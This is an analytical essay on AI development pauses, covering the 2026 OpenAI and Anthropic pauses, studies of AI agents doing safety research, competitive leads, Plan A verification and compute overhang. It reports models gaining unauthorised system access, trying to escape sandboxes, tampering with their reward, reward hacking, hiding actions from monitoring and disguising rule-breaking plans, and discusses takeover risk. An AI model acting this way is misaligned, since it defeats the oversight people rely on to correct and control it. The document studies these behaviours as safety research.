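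Outsiders had less reason to be confident in the result. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

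On 17 November, less than seven weeks after the restart, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. A week later, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told reporters that some unreleased models had become harder to control in internal tests, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). When OpenAI paused in September, it had said that more pauses would probably be necessary as the technology developed and new problems appeared.

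### Anthropic's freezes and delays

Anthropic's most productive pause of the year may have been a little-noticed one in April, when it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. An environment is a practice task with a scoring system, used to train a model by reinforcement learning. A badly made one can reward the model for cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic had been producing environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that some training runs were accidentally rewarding or penalising the model's chain of thought, which could teach the model to hide its reasoning.

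During the freeze, engineers rebuilt the underlying code and the process for reviewing environments. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), they flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from broken tasks to opportunities for cheating, and allowed each one back into use only after someone had fixed it. The company also admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training too long.

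Anthropic began a security drive at about the same time. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, shifted some researchers to safeguards, and stopped work on most new product features. No team could return to its normal work until it had met strict criteria. Most had done so by early summer, two or three months later. That period is a useful measure of how long a well-funded company needs for a first round of serious security work, even when it puts that work ahead of its products. It is also longer than any 2026 training pause for which a company has given an exact length.

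Even so, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Engineers used the time to build a classifier (a program that sorts behaviour into acceptable and suspicious) to detect a model trying to escape from a test, block the attempt and alert a person. They then built a similar one for training. By 31 August most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused, pending manual review or a better classifier.

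In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described OpenAI as pausing days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had in fact slowed parts of its development and testing after the incidents. If journalists who follow these companies closely can't tell which of them has paused, rivals deciding whether to match a pause will find it difficult too.

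Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining raises the same problem. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. The post still accepts that the schedule moved, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic released new models on schedule in September and November. According to UA.News, Amodei accepts that the company's continuing smaller-scale research will make up for some of the lost time, though by no means all of it.

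The delay was still running as of early December, so it is too soon to judge what it achieved. No one will know whether the next model is better aligned until after the company has trained it.

### Repairs and research

Nearly everything that OpenAI and Anthropic demonstrably produced during their 2026 pauses was a repair. They sealed sandboxes, patched software, extended monitoring and removed faulty training tasks. These repairs make an accident less likely with models like the current ones. But nobody learns from them how to give a much more capable model goals that people would be happy with, and a cleverer model may find a way round them.

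The closest thing to a research advance is an experiment that Anthropic published alongside its account of the summer. Its researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments where models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, tampered with its own reward, and gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of the company's public models. This supports the idea that rewarding small acts of cheating can produce a model that would do real harm for a high score.

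This is valuable because it gives developers a specific cause to work on, but it is unclear how much a pause contributed. Quality reviews uncovered some of the 80 environments, and the April freeze may have uncovered a number of them. But the researchers could also have collected faulty environments without pausing training, since others were found by monitoring ordinary training runs. The experiment required training a model, so a pause on all large-model training would have prevented it.

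Other results were discouraging. In a later account of the July incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, but finding a model's most worrying behaviours before release remains difficult, and the company calls the field "unsettled science". A few weeks were enough to add tests for a failure that had already happened, but nobody showed that they were enough to anticipate a new one.

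These cases don't rule out that pauses can produce research. A two-week halt is shorter than the setup time of most projects, and both companies had urgent repairs to make, so they were unlikely to put basic research first. They might also have made many of the same repairs without stopping, but this can't be tested properly because no similar company had the same incidents and kept training. The companies also wrote most of the evidence themselves and had an incentive to describe the time as well spent.

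The pauses may have been short more because of competition than because of how much work there was to do. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company in that position has a strong incentive to resume as soon as it has fixed the flaws it knows about. None of the 2026 pauses required a rival to stop, so they provide almost no evidence of what researchers would do with six months in which nobody was catching up.

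## Is a month of pause worth more once AI can help with the research?

People who favour a later pause expect each month of it to achieve more because AI will be more capable. Researchers would have better models to study, and AI systems would do part of the research. Progress would also be faster by then, so a month's pause would delay more of it. The benefit of having better models to study is hard to dispute, as Astra's ability to recognise tests shows. The rest of the case depends on how much AI speeds up research, and on whether it helps safety research as much as research that makes models more capable.

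### Six months rather than two

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed forecasts of how advanced AI might develop, argued for waiting in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He had not signed the six-month letter, but he supported the later statement that AI posed a risk of human extinction. His main question about any pause was what would happen during it.

Shulman expects progress to speed up enormously once AI can automate the work of improving AI. Around then, AI might also be able to hack the servers it runs on and disable its safeguards. He thinks having six months instead of two for certain safety tasks during that period could make an enormous difference.

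Suppose, for illustration, that AI takes 24 months to get from today's level to automating AI research, and then only two months to become too capable for anyone to control. A four-month pause would delay uncontrollable AI from month 26 to month 30 whether it happened now or during the fast period, even though it would lengthen the slow period by only a sixth and triple the fast one. Faster progress therefore makes a late pause better only if some of the important work can't be done earlier, for example because researchers need to test the models that exist by then, or because governments react only to dangers they can see.

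Much of Shulman's opposition was to voluntary pauses. He argued that if the companies most worried about extinction stopped, the least worried would gain on them, and that a pause by the United States alone would help countries that kept building chip factories and data centres. He said he might view a binding agreement among all the great powers differently. He most favoured an international deal to control the pace of progress around the time when AI research became fully automated. He also feared that an early pause would use up the chance of a later one.

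Davidson put a number on part of this argument, guessing that a pause in two years could do ten times as much good. But he was thinking of problems such as moral reasoning, and he didn't explain how he arrived at ten. There is now some evidence on whether safety research in general would gain as much.

### What the companies measure

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that one of OpenAI's headline figures shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace.

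Anthropic published its own account, *When AI builds itself*, in June. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude now writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's production systems, up from the low single digits before February 2025. According to a summary by gentic.news, the company polled 130 research staff in March, and the median respondent estimated about four times as much output with its Mythos Preview model. Anthropic also compared its models' choices of what to do next in a research session with the human's choices. Its best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

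These figures probably reflect a real change, but they are a poor guide to the speed of research. A company can produce several times as much code without learning several times as much, and the staff estimated their own output. None of the figures separates safety research from work on capabilities.

### Ten faults and a score to improve

The most direct test of AI labour in safety research appeared in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known faults to fix in small language models. The faults included deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, and Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with the company.

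Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, and receive a score from a separate evaluator. It could then look at what the other agents had tried and build on the best results.

To guard against inflated scores, the researchers hid the test questions from the agents, banned them from copying a stronger model's behaviour, and threw out any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents hadn't been told about. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

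For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the comparison favored the agents. The humans couldn't test or revise their ideas before submitting them, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The agents also had little to beat on three of the seven faults, where no human idea both earned a positive score and passed the checks on other abilities.

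Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison. They see the agents as a cheap source of promising methods that people can then refine. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the chips used for training. At that price, running five agents for two days costs less than hiring one researcher for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

In a further test that was closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The model trained on this data scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only those ten faults, so the two versions could still differ greatly in other ways.

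This is encouraging for anyone planning a short pause, because agents like these could start on the first day and finish a round of work within the week. But someone has to build the tests first, and Chen and colleagues point out that there won't be one when a fault is new or was too minor in earlier models for anyone to write a test. Other faults may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and researchers can't run hundreds of experiments of that length in a weekend. Chen and colleagues worry that safety will therefore improve more slowly than capability.

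### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resemble its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

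Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand expected the agents to get stuck, but the agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. However, the reviewers gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents lacked judgement. The one studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of tests too small to settle anything. They could ask an AI reviewer for comments, and across fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

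Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failings. But two papers is a tiny sample, and the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the submissions. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some.

Automated reviewers have rated AI-written papers more favorably. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), papers written by Anthropic's Claude Code received an average automated score of 5.45, slightly above the 5.42 average for human submissions to ICLR, another leading conference. But accepted human papers scored only a quarter of a point higher than rejected ones, so the scores are weak evidence that the AI papers were good.

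The agents that fixed the ten faults and the agents that wrote the two rejected papers ran on the same model, so the task probably explains most of the difference in results. The agents made rapid progress when they had a reliable score to improve, but couldn't tell a promising direction from a dead end without one. Nobody has a reliable score for controlling a system smarter than its makers, the hardest problem a long pause is supposed to solve.

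### Tenfold help and tenfold progress

However fast AI becomes at some parts of research, people still have to do the rest. Anthropic ran into this with its own software. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. The general rule is Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then

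overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose that AI speeds up 70% of safety research tenfold and the other 30% not at all. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 30 + 7 = 37 days, which is about 2.7 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 30 days, or about 3.3 times faster than before.

The overall gain depends heavily on how much work is left for people. The table applies the formula to a job that would take 60 months without AI:

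| Share of the work that AI makes ten times faster | Overall speed-up | Time the job takes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 33 months |
| 70% | 2.7 times | 22 months |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 11 months |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 6.5 months |

AI labour alone could give a tenfold gain only if AI did more than 90% of the work, or did exactly 90% of it instantly. With a 2.7-fold gain, a six-month pause two years from now would complete about 16 of the 60 units of work in the earlier example, instead of all 60. That is still much better than the 6 units a pause today would complete.

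The advantage of waiting may be smaller than this, because AI already helps researchers. If current models double the speed of safety research, a rise to 2.7 times the unaided speed would make a later month of pause only 1.35 times as valuable as a month now.

It could also be larger. The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks, but they could choose projects that suit AI, as Chen and colleagues did. It also leaves out the benefit of having better models to study, which can allow experiments that no amount of extra labour could have made possible before. Davidson's factor of ten could therefore be right for some problems, but the evidence so far doesn't support using it for safety research as a whole.

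### Philosophy and strategy

Dai thinks AI will help least with philosophy and long-term strategy, which he considers some of the most important work. Training an AI system takes either huge amounts of data or feedback that is quick and easy to get, and these fields provide neither. He also fears that AI could set them back, because it may get better at producing plausible arguments and convincing people of them without getting better at finding the truth.

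Davidson replied that he normally expects AI to speed up philosophy and strategy less than mathematics and coding, but more than science and technology, because philosophy needs only thought and doesn't have to wait for experiments. He accepted that AI won't speed up philosophy if it can't do philosophy properly, but said AI systems had seemed pretty good at it so far.

In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents did the experiments well but misinterpreted the results. One agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. Davidson is right that philosophers don't have to wait for experiments, but in a field that consists only of thought, AI would have to rely entirely on the kind of judgement that these agents lacked.

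Anthropic found that its model often picks a better next step in a research session than a person does, which is some evidence that AI judgement is improving. But choosing a next step is much easier than choosing a question worth years of work. A similar test would also be hard to run in philosophy, because the reviewers would disagree about the answers.

### Checking the work

AI-assisted safety research could also go wrong without anyone noticing. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that AI agents could produce a convincing but mistaken case that the next model is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone.

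Developers train AI systems to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that survive training tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

Agents built on the same model are also likely to share blind spots. Suppose each of three safety tests has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. The chance that all three miss it is 1 in 1,000 if the tests are independent, but 1 in 10 if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption. A large number of AI-written studies could therefore be much weaker evidence than it appears. Bowkis and colleagues point out that scientists usually correct such errors through later experiments, but a developer that wrongly declares a dangerous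 model safe may not get another chance.

Deliberate cheating has so far been rare in experiments like these. Chen and colleagues caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but some agents disguised plans that broke the rules. No method in the final results came from a flagged attempt. This is only modestly reassuring, because the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and the final check for cheating used the same model that ran the agents. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating.

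One good reason to pause once AI is doing much of the research is that its results need checking, and a company in a race may not take the time. But checking is slow human work, so it is part of the research that AI doesn't speed up. If researchers spend most of a late pause working out which AI results to believe, each month will be worth much less than one would expect from the number of results.

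### Help for capability research

Models that can do safety research can also make AI more capable. Bowkis and colleagues expect improving capabilities to be the easier task, because developers can usually measure whether a model has become more capable, but nobody can directly measure whether it will behave well in a situation that matters. The companies also worry about this imbalance. Scientific American quotes Anthropic as wanting the option of a slowdown or pause so that alignment research can "keep up". *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on companies to slow down voluntarily as OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research.

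How much this weakens the case for a later pause depends on what the pause stops. If companies stop all research that raises capabilities, they can use the same agents and chips for safety research, and a late pause is most useful. If they stop only the largest training runs, the agents can keep looking for better algorithms and may make faster progress on those than on safety. A pause on pretraining alone, already weak in 2026, would become weaker as agents took over more of the research.

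Even the broadest pause cannot undo what happens before it starts. If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research during the two years of waiting, safety researchers will have better tools when the pause begins, but also more work to do. In the earlier example, a month of pause is worth 2.7 times as much later, but waiting gives no advantage if the safety work needed has also grown from 60 units to 162.

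## How long could a pause last, and how much of the delay would remain afterwards?

A company can pause alone for about as long as its lead over the next developer without falling behind. Countries that pause together can do so for longer, but only while each can check that the others have stopped and will act if they haven't. Faster progress after the pause may cancel part of the delay.

### Political will and time

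*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out how much time for safety work different levels of political will might provide. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

| Who supports the effort | Time available | How people would use it |
|---|---|---|
| The main powers, through a strong agreement | About 10 years | Extensive safety research and a slow, controlled rise in capability |
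| The US government | 1–3 years | Focused safety research |
| The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Hurried safety research, then a handover to AI |
| A small team inside a company | Little | Safety research with limited computing power, to prepare for a handover |
| Almost nobody | None | Trying to increase political will |

A handover here means trusting AI systems to carry on the work, including the work of making their successors safe.

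Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with a strong international agreement and 75% with almost no support. These are one researcher's judgements, and they don't show how much of the reduction in risk comes from the delay itself, because a world able to agree on a ten-year slowdown would probably also use the time more carefully. Greenblatt nevertheless concluded that people should concentrate on the cases that depend on one company or a small team inside it. If he is right, the size of the leading company's lead matters a great deal.

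### How large the leads are

The leads between American companies are small. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one capability score. In its spring 2026 data, OpenAI's best model scored 159, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. Three points correspond to roughly six to ten weeks of progress, judging by how long open models took to close larger gaps. This estimate is rough because the uncertainty in each score is larger than the differences between the companies, and companies don't always release their best models. But it fits Amodei's remark that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and it is near the bottom of Greenblatt's range.

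If the US government made every American company pause, the pause could last only as long as the country's lead over foreign developers, mainly in China. Most published estimates compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. That gap is a reasonable stand-in for the American lead over China because the top open-weight model in Epoch's data, Kimi K2.6, came from the Chinese company Moonshot and scored higher than Qwen 3.6 Max, a closed model from Alibaba, which is also Chinese.

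In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were four months behind the world's best models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model had not been significantly better. The gap grows to six months if the open-weight model has to score higher than the older model, rather than come close to it. Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests that their developers can't see in advance.

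*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. AISI found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated attack than the four-to-seven-month range implies. It fell short of a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier.

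AISI warned against applying its results to other abilities, and said the results didn't show whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models had made in April. Open-weight models seem not to have matched it quickly. The Decoder reports that in a joint British and American test, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so comparing their figures can't show whether the gap has widened since the summer.

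On these estimates, a pause by the United States alone could last around half a year before China caught up, well short of the one to three years in Greenblatt's second case. To pause for that long, the government would first have to widen the lead. Anthropic claims that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped Chinese companies from evading export controls on chips and from using the outputs of American models to copy them. But Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures, and its figure is a forecast of what a policy might achieve, which is much weaker evidence than a measured gap.

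### What a careful company gives up

A four-month lead lasts four months only if the rival keeps up its usual speed. If the rival drops to half speed because it has fewer new models to copy, the lead lasts eight months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI Futures Project's latest scenario, expects something like this. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. He now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Followers would probably slow only a little at the start of a pause, when they still had plenty to copy, and more as they approached the frontier. This effect would do little to extend the lead of an American company whose closest rivals do their own frontier research.

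Shulman's objection, that a voluntary pause shifts influence towards the least careful developers, matters most after the pause has ended. Suppose a careful company has a two-month lead and uses it up on a pause now. Two years later, tests show that its newest model is deceiving people. If the company had kept its lead, it could have stopped for two months to investigate, but now it can't stop without letting a less careful rival overtake it. It may also have lost customers, staff and some influence over industry standards.

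This is a serious objection to a long voluntary pause, but it depends on the careful company keeping a lead in reserve. In Epoch's data, the top score passed from Google to OpenAI in December 2025, back to Google in February 2026, and to OpenAI again in March. When the lead changes this often, it is hard for a company to hold one in reserve for two years. The pauses of 2026 don't settle the question either, because OpenAI and Anthropic stopped for only weeks at a time and both kept releasing models. A law that stopped every company in a country would remove the problem between those companies, but not between countries.

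### Keeping an agreement going

An agreement between the United States and China could last much longer than either country's lead. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes one that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its central proposal, Plan A, resembles the first case in Greenblatt's table.

Each side would need a way to detect cheating by the other. Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move both into data centres that each side could audit. Only a few companies can design AI chips, which makes the supply of new ones easier to control. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that the first monitoring equipment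 would cost less than $10 billion. These estimates come from people who want the plan to succeed, and nobody has tried it on this scale.

Even perfect inspection wouldn't make a country keep its promises. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would have about a 10% chance of building AI as good as top human experts before 2040 without detection, and that the deal has around a 50% chance of dissolving or seriously weakening by then. If the 50% risk were spread evenly over ten years, it would come to about 7% a year, and a two-year pause would have an 87% chance of surviving. The risk might well be higher early on, before inspections worked, or after a change of president.

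Agreeing on terms might be harder than enforcing them. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and give its companies time to catch up. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this would make the plan unacceptable in Washington. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at only 5–20%.

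### Compute overhang

A pause on training runs doesn't usually stop chip production. If companies keep building data centres while they wait, they accumulate a compute overhang, which is computing power that they could use for training but don't. When the pause ends, the first company to resume can go straight to a much larger training run than its last one. It also has more chips for experiments, so it progresses faster than it would have from the same starting point without the pause, and some of the delay disappears. The new model may also be a bigger step up from the old one, which gives testers fewer chances to catch a problem while it is small.

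Suppose that a company is 12 months from building a dangerous model. It pauses for six months, and the extra chips then make its progress 20% faster. The remaining work takes 10 months instead of 12, so the dangerous model arrives after 16 months. The company has regained two months of the six, and the net delay is four. More generally,

net delay = P − T × (1 − 1/k)

where P is the length of the pause, T is the time the remaining work would have taken without one, and k is how many times faster the work goes afterwards. If the same company had waited until it was three months from the dangerous model, it would have regained only half a month. The formula is a simplification, and it fails if T is very large. A company can't regain more time than it spent paused, because it would have had the same chips by that date anyway.

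Overhang is most dangerous when a long pause collapses. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson points out that Plan A holds back software but lets the world's computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, a burst of progress from AI systems doing AI research, about five times faster. An explosion that would originally have taken a year would take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and a day or less if it broke down in 2040. Unused algorithms could make matters worse, because companies could discover methods they weren't allowed to use, and anyone who broke the deal could adopt them all at once.

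A six-month pause would let much less unused computing power build up. At the scenario's early rate of growth, computing power slightly more than doubles in six months. By the same rule of thumb, an explosion that would otherwise have taken two months would take about five weeks, so the pause would still cause a net delay of about five months. Overhang is therefore a weak objection to a short pause just before AI research takes off, but a much stronger objection to a pause of many years that doesn't limit chip production.

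The most direct way to preserve the delay is to stop chips from accumulating during the pause. Karnofsky's ideal pause covered the hardware for large training runs. Davidson leans towards freezing the construction of data centres and chip factories while letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. Governments could later allow more hardware if that looked safer, but would find it very hard to destroy existing hardware. One person who worked on the AI Futures Project's scenario thinks heavy restrictions on computing power could by themselves provide a delay of 15 to 30 years in many cases.

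But software is easier to steal than a data centre. Davidson himself thinks improving AI by adding computing power is probably safer than improving its software, because developers could run large models that reason in readable text rather than smaller ones whose reasoning people can't follow. A hardware freeze would also be expensive, since companies use the same chips to serve customers.

Plan A would instead let the chips accumulate and make them easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada, within American reach. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other country kept sending them encrypted messages. If either country cheated, the other could destroy its data centres, and the world would return to roughly the computing power it had before the deal.

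Davidson doubts that a government would destroy a cheating rival's data centres. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed its data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the robot industry to stop the United States from rebuilding quickly. It could instead keep everything and join the race. If a government took several days to decide, the explosion might already be over. Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval, but this would require a lot of trust in AI at a time when nobody can yet trust the AI that the plan is meant to deal with.

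Governments could also limit the size of training runs after a pause, so that companies had to scale up in steps. This would prevent the sudden jump only while governments could enforce the limit, so political support would have to outlast the pause.

### What researchers keep

Net delay measures how much later a dangerous model arrives, but not how much research people do in the meantime. In the six-month example, researchers get six months to study the existing models, and what they learn remains useful even if developers later make up two of those months.

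Losing those two months still sets back safety research, because researchers have ten months between the end of the pause and the dangerous model instead of twelve. Suppose that safety researchers complete one unit of work a month during the pause and, with better AI help, 2.7 units a month afterwards. The pause adds six units and the lost months remove 5.4, so the net gain is only 0.6 units. If the company also doubles the number of people doing safety research during the pause, the pause adds 12 units and the net gain is 6.6. A pause that moves people and chips into safety research can therefore be worthwhile even if developers regain much of the time, but the net delay matters much more if the safety team carries on as before.

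### A temporary pause that becomes permanent

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, worried instead that a pause might never end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he argued that campaigning for a pause without specifying its length could make an indefinite one more likely. He thought an indefinite pause would be substantially worse than a brief one and would probably do more harm than good.

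Barnett divided past moratoria into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite bans. He put the 1974 recombinant DNA moratorium in the first group, along with the 2014 halt to funding for gain-of-function research, although that halt lasted more than three years. Human reproductive cloning provides a clear example of a lasting ban, since many countries prohibited it after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and the prohibitions remain. But there would be far more pressure to lift a permanent halt to AI progress, because companies and governments would lose a great deal from it, whereas few people would benefit from cloning a person.

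A permanent ban would also have to become stricter over time. As chips and algorithms improve, developers need less hardware for the same capability, so inspectors would eventually have to watch small data centres as well as large ones. Barnett worried that this could lead towards totalitarianism. One critic agreed that an indefinite pause was the wrong goal but said it didn't follow that campaigning for a pause carried a substantial risk of totalitarianism. The critic also argued that a pause need not stop all progress, including progress on safety, since continued research could give people grounds to end it. Barnett replied that he had argued mainly against an indefinite pause, and that a brief one might be beneficial.

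Kokotajlo sees the possibility of an indefinite pause as a safeguard. Plan A lets the pause continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved, and he isn't sure that even a decade would be enough. If nobody can make a more capable system safe, a continuing pause is serving its purpose, and Barnett's concern applies only if governments keep the ban after the danger has passed. Compute overhang makes it harder to judge whether the danger has passed. If chips keep accumulating, restarting becomes riskier each year, and a cautious regulator could reasonably extend the pause even while safety research was going well.

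## When would Nick Bostrom's model pause, and for how long?

A developer's lead over its rivals helps show how long a pause could last, but not how much waiting would be worthwhile. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, published a formal model of how long to wait in February 2026. The pause in his model comes late, when a developer could deploy AGI but holds it back. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

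*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only the interests of people now alive, so extinction is bad in its model only because it kills those people. On this view, waiting has a serious downside, because about 170,000 people die every day and a successful superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient, and a better surgeon may be available later, but the disease could kill the patient first.

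Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that with it, everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises average life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. He has since said that it would be highly misleading to read this as a claim that a 97% risk is acceptable.

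### The equation

The main model adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. It has five variables:

- t is the number of years until launch.
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g).
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, set at 1/40, or 2.5%.
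- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, set at 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.

The average number of years that people can expect to live is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term covers life before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best delay is the one that makes E(t) as large as possible:

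t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If this comes out at zero or below, the best choice is to launch immediately.

Suppose that the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Waiting one year removes about five percentage points of risk. During that year 2.5% of people die of other causes, but they would have had a 50% chance of dying from the launch anyway, so waiting loses only about 1.25 points and is clearly worthwhile. After 9.4 years the risk is down to about 19%, and it is best to launch then because the gain and loss from waiting another year would both be about two points.

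### Why very slow and very fast progress both favour a short wait

The delays below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column follows from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 80% | Risk at launch if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 50% |
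| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 0.5% |

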